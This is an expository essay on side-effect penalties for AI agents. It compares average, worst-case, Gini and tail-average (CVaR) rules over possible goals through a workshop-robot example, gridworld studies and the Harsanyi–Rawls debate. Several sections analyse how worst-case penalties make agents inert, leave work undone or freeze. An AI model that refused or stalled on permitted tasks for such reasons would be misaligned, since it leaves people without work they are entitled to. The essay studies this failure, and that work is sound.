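The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues used a list with one goal for every possible state of the surroundings, where reaching the state is worth 1. One of these goals is to reach exactly the state that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. If the agent makes a change that nobody can reverse, the attainable value of that goal falls from 1 to 0, which is the largest possible loss. The worst-case loss is therefore the same whether the agent breaks an egg or burns down the kitchen.

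An agent penalized by the maximum over this list would make the same mistake as the reversibility agent, which pushed a box into a corner because it lost its whole extra reward whichever way it pushed. Both pushes would have a worst-case loss of 1, so the agent would take the same shortest path.

The first assumption about harm is much weaker when changes are reversible. If the agent leaves a world in which every goal is at most one step further away, and the discount factor is 0.99, no goal loses more than 0.01. The rule still makes the agent do nothing if the penalty's weight is high enough, but the weight needed is a hundred times higher than for a loss of 1. A worst-case penalty therefore suits a robot whose changes can be undone, such as one that stacks chairs, better than one that cooks.

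Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, describe a robot that has to turn off a switch at the far side of a building. One route dirties a carpet, and the others require the robot to move a box and open a door. The robot doesn't know whether its user minds any of these changes, so no route is known to be safe. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), the same researchers had proposed treating everything of unknown importance as if the user had forbidden the robot to change it. This amounts to a worst-case rule that attaches a goal to each such object and counts any change to it as an unacceptable loss.

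Under that rule the robot can stay where it is, which Zhang and colleagues call "trivially safe". They didn't consider this a solution, so they also required the robot to reach the switch. When no permitted route exists, it has to ask the user about particular objects or report that it cannot do the job safely. The goals considered here are few and ordinary, so the robot can end up doing nothing even when the list contains no far-fetched wishes.

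Robots that move among people can fail in a related way, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The planner judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points out that performance suffers before the robot stops. It cites one study in which performance worsened threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot froze only at 0.55. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes robots that keep replanning without moving, because each time the planner rates waiting slightly better than committing to either path. It lists overly conservative safety margins as one cause. These planners account for collisions and not for other people's possible goals, but they show that a real machine can run out of acceptable actions in an ordinary setting.

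The way a designer measures loss can have the same effect as a longer list. If the robot in the workshop records only whether each goal is still possible, both ways of clearing have a worst-case loss of 1, even without the photographer, because both move the tools. The robot clears quickly at weights below 10 and does nothing at weights above 10.

Detailed measurements create a different problem, because the losses have to be on a common scale. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that different agents may gain rewards at very different scales, and that weights to correct for this may be hard to find. If the penalty uses the maximum loss over goals, a single goal whose losses run into the thousands can determine every choice, however accurately the designer has measured the others.

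### Probabilities just above zero

With the worst-case rule, the designer doesn't need to estimate whether a goal has a probability of 0.01 or 0.001, but whether the probability is tiny or zero becomes decisive. At a weight of 1, the robot does nothing whether the photographer's goal has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion, but it clears the room carefully if the probability is exactly zero.

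Experience rarely solves this problem. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies it by a factor that reflects how well the goal fits the evidence, so a positive probability stays positive unless the evidence rules the goal out completely. After a thousand mornings without a photographer, the goal is less likely, but the robot still does nothing. A robot that averaged over the goals would gradually give this one less influence. A designer could tell the robot to ignore goals below some chosen probability, but would then have to estimate small probabilities again.

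In practice, an agent may take the maximum over a random sample of goals because the full list is too long. Suppose the workshop robot samples 30 goals from the distribution, with replacement, and uses a weight of 1. In about 72% of samples, neither the prototype goal nor the photographer's appears, and the robot clears quickly. In about 25%, the prototype goal appears without the photographer's, and the robot clears carefully. In the remaining 3%, the photographer's goal appears and the robot does nothing. Sampling makes the robot less likely to do nothing, but it removes the guarantee for rare goals, which was the reason for using the maximum.

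### Harmless by definition

The proof also assumes that doing nothing causes no loss. With an inaction baseline, this is true by definition because the robot measures loss against the outcome of doing nothing. It doesn't show that doing nothing is good for anyone.

Naiff and Goel also use the example of the self-driving car that crashes if it does nothing, in their case on a bend. Under an inaction baseline, the crash has a loss of zero. Steering round the bend is better for almost everyone, but gains don't reduce the penalty. If the list of possible goals is varied enough to include that of a scrap dealer who could use the wreck, steering also harms one of those goals. If the penalty's weight is high enough, the worst-case rule then makes the car crash.

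In the inertness argument, the baseline plan wins because it is the only plan certain to have no loss, but the baseline need not be inaction. If the designer measures harm against a carefully cleared workshop, careful clearing has no loss, and quick clearing has a worst-case loss of 95, from the prototype. Doing nothing also harms no listed goal by this measure, but it earns nothing. The robot therefore clears carefully at every weight above 0.021, even with the photographer on the list.

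This baseline removes the inertness completely, but the designer must know in advance what a carefully cleared workshop looks like. Designers who knew this for every job would have much less need for a side-effect penalty. The baseline also does not protect the photographer's goal, since the picture is already impossible in it.

### The doll and the worst-case level

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a worst-case agent in 2022 that was not inert. Their agent received extra reward when it finished, and they compared three formulas for that reward. Two were the average attainable value of the final state and the clipped average. The third was a worst case:

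**worst-case level = smallest value of the final state among value functions with a probability above zero**

This is the lowest *level* of attainable value, not the largest fall from a baseline.

Six agents enter a gridworld one at a time, each from its own entrance. Each agent's goal is to play with a doll and then exit the way it came, and it loses 1 point per step. The first agent decides where to leave the doll for the others. It weights its own reward by 1 and the extra reward by 10, and assigns equal probabilities to the agents' value functions.

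With the average, the first agent put the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents. With the worst-case level, it put the doll where the longest distance was as short as possible. With the clipped average, it didn't move the doll, because doing so would have given the sixth agent a longer walk. An agent with no extra reward took the doll away with it.

The worst-case agent moved the doll because leaving it in place had no special status. The agent farthest away already had a low value, and moving the doll closer to it raised the minimum. If we ignore discounting, each square the doll moves saves that agent two steps, one in each direction, which is worth 20 points to the first agent at a weight of 10. The sixth agent's longer walk did not affect the reward as long as another agent was worse off.

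Under a rule based on worst-case loss, the first agent would instead have played with the doll and left it in place, as it did with the clipped average. Moving the doll harms the sixth agent, and leaving it harms nobody compared with the starting state. The experiment was a single example in a small gridworld, but it shows that a paper's "worst case" may refer to a rule that encourages an agent to intervene.

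Using the level can also fail. If a seventh agent is behind a solid wall and can never reach the doll, its value is the lowest possible wherever the doll ends up, so the minimum never changes and the extra reward is a constant. The first agent then behaves as if it had no extra reward and takes the doll away from everybody. In the workshop, a possible goal of using a kiln that nobody can repair would have the same effect. If its attainable value is 0 under every plan and all other values are above 0, the minimum is always 0 and the robot clears quickly at every weight. With worst-case loss, the kiln goal would not affect the penalty, because its value doesn't fall.

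*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives some further evidence against using worst-case reward levels. It compared plans that maximise the lowest possible reward with plans that minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available plan. The plans that maximised the lowest reward took much less time to compute but had far higher regret under the true reward. The comparison somewhat favours the regret rule, because it measures both kinds of plan by regret, which only that rule is designed to reduce.

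Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also found that an agent can stall even without a baseline. In their set-up, the extra reward arrives only when the agent finishes, so if that reward is negative, the agent may put off finishing forever. They proved that an agent using the average always finishes if three conditions hold: every step has a negative reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and some policy is certain to finish. An agent that might go on forever would then expect an infinitely negative total reward, while finishing gives a finite one. The proof doesn't depend on the average, so it also covers an agent using the lowest level, as long as that level is finite.

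### A worst case over what the designer meant

The best-known experiment with worst-case planning over possible rewards is in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), where the agent is uncertain about what its own designer wants. The paper treats the reward function the designer writes down as evidence about the intended one. The designer chose that function with certain training environments in mind, so any other function that would have produced similar behaviour there is about equally likely to be the intended one, even if it differs greatly in new environments.

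The test world, Lavaland, is a gridworld in which the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The training maps contain 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. No training map had lava, so the written reward is not a reliable guide to its value, and the robot has to consider that lava might be good, harmless or terrible.

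Averaging over the possible rewards does not help much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is the same as maximising the mean of the possible reward functions. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, the two possibilities cancel and the robot may walk straight across it. They therefore drew a sample of possible reward functions and had the robot choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample was highest.

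The experiments measured how often the robot touched lava. When the robot could directly identify each kind of terrain, it avoided lava much better than a robot that followed the written reward literally. It also did better in a second version, in which lava looked like the target to one of two sensors. In two harder versions, the robot had no label for lava and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. When the designer's reward was based directly on those numbers, the results were about as good as in the easy versions. When it was based on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

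The robot can apply the worst case to the whole path or to each step separately. Applying it to each step is more cautious, because a different reward function can be the worst one at every step. It also avoided lava much more reliably in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the robot works from a sample of reward functions. In the stepwise version, different functions in the sample can give low rewards to different kinds of dangerous terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single function that gives low rewards to all of them.

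Their appendix explains why such a rule needs a reference point. Take two actions and two equally likely reward functions, with these invented numbers:

| | Reward function A | Reward function B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Second action | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| First action, relative to the second | 6 | −1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Second action, relative to itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

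On the original numbers, both the average and the worst case favour the first action. The last two rows subtract the second action's reward from both actions, 4 points under function A and 6 under function B. The difference between the actions stays the same under each function, so the average still favours the first action, but the worst case now favours the second. When actions are compared by their worst case, the one used as the zero point wins unless some alternative is at least as good under every possible reward function. This is the inertness argument with the second action replacing doing nothing.

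Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points for measuring reward. If the initial state counts as zero, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain, which they consider desirable. If the average features of the training runs count as zero, it falls back on behaviour similar to what it would have done in training. The third option compares each path with the other paths available under the same reward function. The training reference worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. The result fits the workshop example, in which a baseline of sensible work kept the robot both active and careful. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension of the method, still describes both the worst case and a comparison with baseline features as ways to plan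 cautiously.

The Lavaland robot remained active because its maps usually had a path over familiar ground. However, its caution makes it avoid anything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would walk around just as it walks around lava, unless it could ask the designer about it.

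## One person with an unknown goal, or many people with different goals

In the workshop table, the prototype goal has a probability of 0.01 because the robot doesn't know what the next user will want. The same number could also mean that 10 of the workshop's 1,000 users want to finish a prototype, or that the designer gives this goal 1% of the total importance. The expected loss is the same in all three cases, but it describes a different harm in each, and other rules for combining the losses can give different answers.

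### What the weights stand for

Klassen and colleagues allow more than one meaning. Their 2022 paper deals with symbolic planning, in which an agent describes its surroundings as a set of true or false facts and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards. The designer lists pairs of a possible goal and the agent that might pursue it, and gives every pair a weight. Then

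**goal side-effect score(plan) = sum of the weights of the pairs whose goal has become unreachable**

The pair has to include the agent because agents have different abilities. If a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, the robot can still reach it, but a shorter agent cannot.

In the wildlife example, the beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to reach a fountain. With all weights set to 1, the robot truck's direct route scores 3 because its oil blocks all three goals. The route with cleaning scores 1 because it blocks only the wood.

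If the weights are the probabilities that a particular animal comes next with a particular goal, say one third each, the score is the probability that the truck has blocked that animal, which is 1 for the direct route and one third for the route with cleaning. Klassen and colleagues also suggest weights that express importance, for a designer who wants other agents to stay free to pursue even goals they will probably never choose. The wood could then have a large weight even though the beaver nearly always goes to the tree.

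The weights can also be shares of a population. Suppose 1,000 people use the workshop in the morning, in the same proportions as in the table. With a single user, only the loss to that user's real goal matters, but with 1,000 users all the losses occur, to different people. After quick clearing, 300 people lose 1 point each, 89 lose 2 points each and 11 lose 100 points each. The total loss is 1,578 points and the average is 1.578, as before.

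A penalty on the average, with a weight of 1, still makes the robot clear quickly. A penalty on the total makes it do nothing, since even careful clearing makes people lose 628 points in total and earns only 8. The average also depends on people the robot doesn't affect. If another 9,000 people start using the workshop and want only the bench, the average loss from quick clearing drops to about 0.16, although nobody loses less.

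The two situations also differ in who bears the loss. A single user who may lose a prototype also gets a clear room, so taking the risk may be in that person's interest. In the population, 11 people lose a lot while the others get a clear room and lose little or nothing.

The worst-case rule depends heavily on whether the weights express probability or importance. The rule is meant to ignore probabilities, but a designer who sets weights for importance wants them to affect the choice, so the robot has to multiply each loss by its weight before taking the maximum. If the workshop weights express importance, the largest weighted loss is 1 for quick clearing (the prototype) and 0.3 for careful clearing (the tools), and the robot clears carefully at penalty weights between about 2.9 and 26.7. When the same numbers were probabilities, the photographer's goal made the robot do nothing at every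 penalty weight above 0.1.

Klassen and colleagues tested their method on 12 small planning problems with all weights set to 1, so the results don't show which reading works better. An ordinary planner blocked at least one possible goal in five of the problems. Their planner blocked one goal in the wildlife problem and none in the others, but it took 38 seconds on the wildlife problem instead of half a second. Changing as few facts as possible was a poor substitute. In one problem, the plan that did this changed 2 facts instead of 6 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

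The method checks each goal separately, as if only one agent will act after the robot. This suits a single user whose goal is unknown. If the robot leaves one carton of milk and two cooks both need it, the method counts each cook's goal as reachable, even though only one of them will get the milk.

### Harsanyi's argument for the average

The economist John Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would choose the average for a population too. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone who compares two social systems without knowing which position they would have in either. With *n* people in the society, this person assumes a probability of 1/*n* for each position and maximises expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person concerned. The expected utility is then

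**(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) ÷ n**

which is the average utility of everyone in the society. The argument turns a population into uncertainty about a single person, so the two readings of the weights lead to the same rule.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi also derives the result without the imagined choice. He assumes that each person's preferences, and those of a moral observer, meet the usual standards of consistency under uncertainty. He also assumes that if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the observer prefers A. The observer must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights. If the observer also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal.

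The philosopher John Rawls objected that nothing supports the probability of 1/*n*. According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted that equal probabilities are reasonable if someone in complete ignorance has to use probabilities at all, but rejected probabilities that don't rest on evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. If someone is offered a free choice between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows which result they consider at least as likely as the other. He argued that people who prepare only for the worst similarly act as if it were certain or nearly certain.

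The workshop supports a weaker version of this reply. With a penalty weight of 1, the worst-case robot stays idle for the photographer's sake. An averaging robot would do the same if the photographer's goal had a probability above about 0.085. The worst-case robot therefore behaves as if that goal were at least 85 times as likely as the table says, though not as if the photographer were certain to come.

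### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) also starts from people who choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. In this "original position", nobody knows their class, social status or natural talents. Equal shares are an obvious starting point, because nobody has a reason to accept less than the others. People can then agree to inequalities that also benefit whoever has least. The result is the difference principle, which judges institutions by how well the worst-off people do under them.

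Harsanyi objected that the difference principle gives absolute priority to the worst-off, however little they gain. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with it. The difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, whereas maximizing average utility favors treating the otherwise healthy one.

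According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted such implications because he thought they followed from Kant's rule against using people merely as tools for others' benefit. Harsanyi answered that refusing somebody a drug they have no prior right to does not use them. If it did, giving the drug to the cancer patient would also use the other patient, and for a much smaller benefit.

Another of Harsanyi's examples concerns one person's choice under uncertainty. Someone in New York can keep a dull, badly paid job or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so anyone who follows the worst-case rule has to stay, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi called it extremely irrational to let behaviour depend entirely on such unlikely events.

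This example damages the worst-case rule more than it damages Rawls's theory. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already called the principle for distributing goods fairly and the rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things" and promised reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) likewise argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither had simply made a mistake in decision theory. On this account, Rawls's model without probabilities represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal probabilities represent an impersonal point of view.

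### From a society to a side-effect penalty

Harsanyi's argument applies best when the robot serves one person whose goal it doesn't know. The robot actually has to choose under uncertainty, and it doesn't have to imagine becoming one of the users, since Harsanyi says his reasoning also works for a sympathetic outsider. When the robot serves many people with different goals, the designer must also accept that one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

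One of his assumptions is that a plan that helps somebody and harms nobody ranks above doing nothing. This fails for penalties that ignore gains, because both options have a loss of zero. If the robot counts the gain in each possible outcome as zero before averaging, it may oppose a plan that everyone prefers. An equal chance of gaining 10 points or losing 5 is worth 2.5 points to the person who gets it, but its expected loss is also 2.5. His theorem therefore supports averaging levels of attainable value more directly than averaging losses.

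Much less of Rawls's argument carries over. His principles govern a society's basic institutions, not single acts such as clearing a room. They also protect the people with the lowest position, who may not be those with the largest loss. The photographer, for example, could be the richest person in the building. Similarly, in the antibiotic example, if going without the drug counts as a loss, the otherwise healthy patient has more to lose, so a rule that minimises the largest loss gives that patient the drug. The plane example, however, applies fully to the worst-case loss over one person's possible goals.

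Rawls recommended the worst-case rule only for some uncertain choices. He considered it plausible when probability estimates deserve little trust, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options might lead to something unacceptable. A designer may well distrust the workshop's probabilities. But the guaranteed minimum there is an uncleared room, and anyone who bought a robot to clear it probably cares about getting more.

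### Averaging before or after taking the maximum

When the robot is uncertain about several people's goals, it has to combine losses across people and across each person's possible goals. The order in which it does this can change which plan it chooses. In an invented example, under plan 1 Ann loses either 10 or 0 points with equal probability, depending on what she wants, and Ben loses 4. Under plan 2, each of them loses 6 for certain.

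| Quantity to minimise | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over people and possible goals | 4.5 | 6 | Plan 1 |
| Expected loss of the worst-off person | 5 | 6 | Plan 1 |
| Expected loss of whoever turns out to lose most | 7 | 6 | Plan 2 |
| Worst possible loss | 10 | 6 | Plan 2 |

The expected loss of the worst-off person averages over each person's possible goals and then takes the maximum over people. Ann's expected loss under plan 1 is 5, which is more than Ben's 4 but less than the 6 points they each lose under plan 2. The third row takes the maximum over people within each outcome and then averages over outcomes. Under plan 1, Ann loses the most in one outcome (10 points) and Ben loses the most in the other (4 points), so the average is 7.

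*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), a short paper by the team behind *Be Considerate*, suggests the order in the second row but applies it to levels. The robot would use the expected return of whichever agent is worst off. The team's earlier worst case took the minimum over all possible value functions without recording whose they were.

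A rule that averages each person's loss over chance before comparing people favors sharing the risk fairly. If a robot has to move either Ann's or Ben's work every night, and the person whose work is moved loses 10 points, always moving Ann's gives her an expected loss of 10 each night, while tossing a coin gives each of them an expected loss of 5. The worst possible loss is 10 in both cases, so a worst-case rule gives no reason to toss the coin. But a fair chance beforehand doesn't reduce the loss for the person whose work is moved.

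The rule for the worst-off person can also keep the robot from being inert, depending on what the robot knows about its users. If every user has the workshop's goal distribution, they all have the same expected loss, 1.578 or 0.628, and the rule gives the same result as averaging. If the robot knows that one user is the photographer, that user's expected loss is 100 under both plans, and the robot does nothing at penalty weights above 0.1, as it does under the worst-case rule.

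### Between the average and the worst-off

Alamdari and colleagues also mention the *generalised Gini* rule, which gives more weight to people who are worse off without ignoring everyone else. Applied to losses, it sorts people from the largest loss to the smallest and uses weights that never increase along the list:

**Gini loss(plan) = w₁ × largest loss + w₂ × second-largest loss + … + wₙ × smallest loss**

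with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 and a sum of 1. Equal weights give the average, and a first weight of 1 gives the largest loss. The tail average is the case in which the worst-affected people share the weight equally and the others get none. The weights belong to places in the order, so nobody has a permanent claim to the largest one.

To apply this to the workshop, suppose five people come in the morning, one with each goal. Their losses are 100, 100, 2, 1 and 0 under quick clearing and 100, 5, 2, 1 and 0 under careful clearing. The Gini weights below are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

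| Rule | Quick clearing | Careful clearing | Penalty weights at which the robot clears carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.6 | 21.6 | about 0.11 to 0.37 |
| Generalised Gini | 60.5 | 35.2 | about 0.08 to 0.23 |
| Largest loss only | 100 | 100 | none |

The Gini rule counts the second-largest loss, so it still distinguishes the two ways of clearing when the photographer loses 100 under both. A lexical version of the difference principle, which Rawls favoured where a more specific rule was needed, also breaks the tie. If two plans are equally bad for the worst-off person, it compares them for the second worst-off, and so on. A robot that followed this rule and had to clear the room would clear it carefully. However, the rule only ranks plans, with doing nothing at the top, and gives the robot no number to weigh against its task reward.

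Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, take another route. Their agent has no outside task and tries to preserve and increase people's power to reach whatever goals they may have. Each goal has an attainable value between 0 and 1, the probability that the person reaches it. With their preferred settings, the calculation for each moment starts as follows:

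**effective goals(person) = sum over goals of (probability of reaching the goal)²**

**shortfall = sum over people of 1 ÷ effective goals(person)**

The agent prefers states with a low shortfall. Squaring the probability of reaching each goal rewards reliability. A person who can reach either of two goals for certain has 2 effective goals, whereas a person with a 50% chance of reaching each of four has only 1. A further exponent, slightly above 1 in the experiment, discourages large swings in power over time.

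The division protects people with few options. If Ann and Ben can each reach two goals for certain, the shortfall is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the agent leaves Ann with only one, her share alone is 1, so no number of extra goals for Ben can bring the total back to 1. Heitzig and Potham describe this as protecting a person's last binary choice.

The protection is weaker when several people benefit. With three people and two goals each, the shortfall is 1.5. If Ann drops to one goal and the other two rise to five each, the shortfall falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the agent would take away Ann's last choice. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the general condition. If each person's effective goals are raised to a power ξ before the division, gains to *k* other people who started with two goals each cannot outweigh Ann's loss as long as *k* is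 at most 2^ξ − 1. An exponent of 1 protects her against gains to one other person, and protecting her against gains to a million requires an exponent of about 20. At such exponents, the rule depends almost entirely on the worst-off. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they defend it on the grounds that everyone has minimal individual rights.

Their rule treats one person's goals in the opposite way. A person with a 0.5 chance of achieving each of two goals has 0.5 effective goals, while a person with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.82. The agent would therefore make a difficult goal almost impossible to make an easier one more reliable. The rule protects people with few options, but not a rare goal of somebody who has many others.

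The 2025 experiment had only one person, so it doesn't test the trade-offs between people. It took place in a small gridworld, where the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that the person could pass. It learned this in all five training runs. The 2026 paper adds proofs but no new experiment.

### A common unit for different losses

All these rules compare losses across different goals, so changing the scale of one goal's losses can change what the robot does. If the workshop's designer multiplies the losses to the prototype goal by ten, the expected loss rises to 10.578 for quick clearing but only to 1.078 for careful clearing. At a penalty weight of 1, the averaging robot then switches from quick to careful clearing. Rescaling can also change the choice under the worst-case rule. Without the photographer, the robot using that rule clears carefully at the same weight.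 If the designer multiplies the losses to the tools goal by ten, careful clearing has a worst-case loss of 10 and a score of −2, so the robot does nothing.

A robot that learns a person's rewards from behaviour can't learn their scale, because multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to all of a goal's values doesn't affect a penalty on losses, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. But a rule based on the lowest level of value across goals needs a common zero as well as a common unit.

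Weighting a person's losses by importance can have the same effect as changing the unit they are measured in. In an example that Alamdari and colleagues take from their earlier paper, an AI agent and a person, Bob, are walking to an exit and lose 1 point per step. Alice loses 20 points if somebody walks through her flowers. When the agent gives Alice no weight, it walks through them. With a weight of 1, it goes round them. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which also forces Bob to take the longer path. The agent would behave the same way if Alice's weight were 1 and she lost 200 points when her flowers were trampled, because the calculation uses only the product of weight and loss.

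The simplest normalisation puts every goal on a scale from 0 to 1. Heitzig and Potham use the probability of reaching a goal partly because it prevents "utility monsters", people whose utility has no upper limit and can outweigh everybody else's. But on this scale, as in the future-task method, being certain to lose the bench for a morning counts as much as being certain to lose the prototype forever, unless the designer adds weights for importance.

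Another method assigns the same number to everyone's best outcome and the same lower number to everyone's worst. If the workshop's designer divides each goal's losses by its largest loss under any of the plans, moving the tools has a loss of 1, just like destroying the prototype. The expected losses are then 0.400 and 0.391, and the robot doesn't clear carefully at any penalty weight. A third method treats the smallest difference that each person can notice as one unit. Somebody who distinguishes a hundred degrees of satisfaction between the worst and best outcomes would then count ten times as much as somebody who distinguishes ten. Rawls criticised both methods, and Harsanyi agreed that they need arbitrary moral assumptions.

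The 2019 version of attainable utility preservation divides the penalty by the sum of the attainable values. This rescales the whole penalty, but a goal whose values are ten times as large still counts for ten times as much in the sum of changes.

Harsanyi's own method is empathy. To judge how much it matters to students whether their dormitory serves fish, an observer should imagine having the students' tastes, education and background, and ignore any personal dislike of fish. Harsanyi admitted that such estimates can be quite wrong when the observer knows little about the person. A robot that chose random goals because it had no information about people couldn't make these estimates, so its designer would have to.

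Choices between gambles provide firmer evidence, but only about one person at a time. In Harsanyi's example, somebody pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, so the $1,000 matters to that person at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Similarly, if a workshop's only user would accept at most a 1% risk of losing the prototype to stop the robot from moving the tools, losing the prototype is 100 times as bad for that user as having the tools moved. Asking two users the same question gives a separate scale for each, and the designer still has to decide how many points on Ann's scale equal one point on Ben's.

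## Penalising the average loss to the worst-affected goals

In the workshop, a robot that averages over all the possible goals destroys the prototype, while one that considers only the largest loss stops working because of the photographer. An intermediate rule is to average the loss over only the goals that a plan harms most, up to a fixed fraction of the total probability called the *tail share*. With a tail share of 5%, the robot takes goals in order of decreasing loss until their probabilities add up to 0.05. The average loss over these goals is the *tail average*, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall.

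The tail average comes from finance, where researchers proposed it to replace a simpler measure called value at risk.

### Value at risk

*Value at risk* is a quantile of the loss, the point at which the worst cases begin:

**value at risk(plan) = smallest x for which the probability of a loss above x is at most the tail share**

Under quick clearing, the loss exceeds 1 with probability 0.100 and exceeds 2 with probability 0.011, so the value at risk at a tail share of 5% is 2. Careful clearing has the same value at risk, because it differs only in the loss to the prototype goal, which lies beyond the quantile. With a penalty weight of 1, quick clearing scores 8 and careful clearing scores 6, so the robot sweeps the prototype into the scrap, and it would do so even if the prototype were worth a million points.

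A smaller tail share can save the prototype, but only within a narrow range. When the share is between 0.1% and 1.1%, the value at risk is 100 for quick clearing and 5 for careful clearing, so the robot clears carefully. A designer who raised the share from 1% to 1.2% would no longer protect the prototype.

Value at risk can also miss harm that is divided between tasks. Suppose a robot clears two rooms, and each job has an independent 4% chance of causing somebody a loss of 100 points. At a tail share of 5%, each job has a value at risk of 0, so a designer who penalises each job separately would apply no penalty. But the chance that at least one job goes wrong is 7.84%, so the two together have a value at risk of 100. The tail average is 80 for each job and 103.2 for both. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that the tail average of a combined loss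 never exceeds the sum of the separate tail averages, so penalising the jobs separately by tail average can't understate their combined penalty.

### The tail average for a list of goals

The usual shorthand for the tail average is "the average of the losses beyond the quantile". This works for continuous distributions, but it gives the wrong answer for a short list of goals. In the workshop, the prototype and photograph goals have a combined probability of only 0.011. The next goal, using the offcuts, has a probability of 0.089, and adding all of it would take the total to 0.100. The correct calculation splits that goal. It counts 0.039 of the offcuts' probability as part of the tail and leaves the other 0.050 out:

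- quick clearing: (0.011 × 100 + 0.039 × 2) ÷ 0.05 = 23.56
- careful clearing: (0.001 × 100 + 0.01 × 5 + 0.039 × 2) ÷ 0.05 = 4.56

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) gives a formula that does the splitting automatically:

**tail average(plan) = minimum over thresholds t of [t + expected value of max(0, loss − t) ÷ tail share]**

For both ways of clearing, the best threshold is the value at risk, 2. Quick clearing then has an expected excess of 0.011 × 98 = 1.078, and 2 + 1.078 ÷ 0.05 is again 23.56. With this formula, a computer can also search for the best plan and the best threshold at the same time. Rockafellar and Uryasev do this in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* to find a low-risk portfolio and its value at risk in one calculation.

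| | Quick clearing | Careful clearing | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Value at risk, 5% tail share | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score with value at risk as the penalty | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Tail average, 5% tail share | 23.56 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Score with the tail average as the penalty | −13.56 | 3.44 | 0 |

Papers on uncertain rewards mostly write these formulas for returns, where a low number is bad. The agent then maximises the average return in the lower tail, and the minimum in the formula becomes a maximum. The meaning of α also varies between papers. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* it is the tail share itself, while *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses α = 0.95 for a tail share of 5%. Changing the signs converts between the return and loss versions of the formulas, but it doesn't turn a return into a loss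 as defined here, because a return has no baseline.

### Three ranges of the tail share

The tail average equals the expected loss when the tail share is 1, and approaches the worst-case loss as the share shrinks towards zero. In the workshop, with a penalty weight of 1, two comparisons give three ranges of tail share, and the robot acts differently in each.

Careful clearing causes 95 points less loss to the prototype goal than quick clearing, and the same loss to every other goal. If the tail's share is at least 0.011, the tail is large enough to include both severe goals, and the two plans' tail averages differ by 0.01 × 95 ÷ share. Careful clearing earns 2 fewer points of reward, so it scores higher if 0.95 ÷ share is above 2, which means a share below 0.475.

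Doing nothing scores 0, so careful clearing beats it if its tail average is below 8. For shares between 0.011 and 0.100, that average is

(0.1 + 0.05 + 2 × (share − 0.011)) ÷ share = 2 + 0.128 ÷ share

which falls below 8 once the share exceeds about 0.021.

| Tail share | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.021 | Nothing |
| About 0.021 to 0.475 | Clears carefully |
| Above about 0.475 | Clears quickly |

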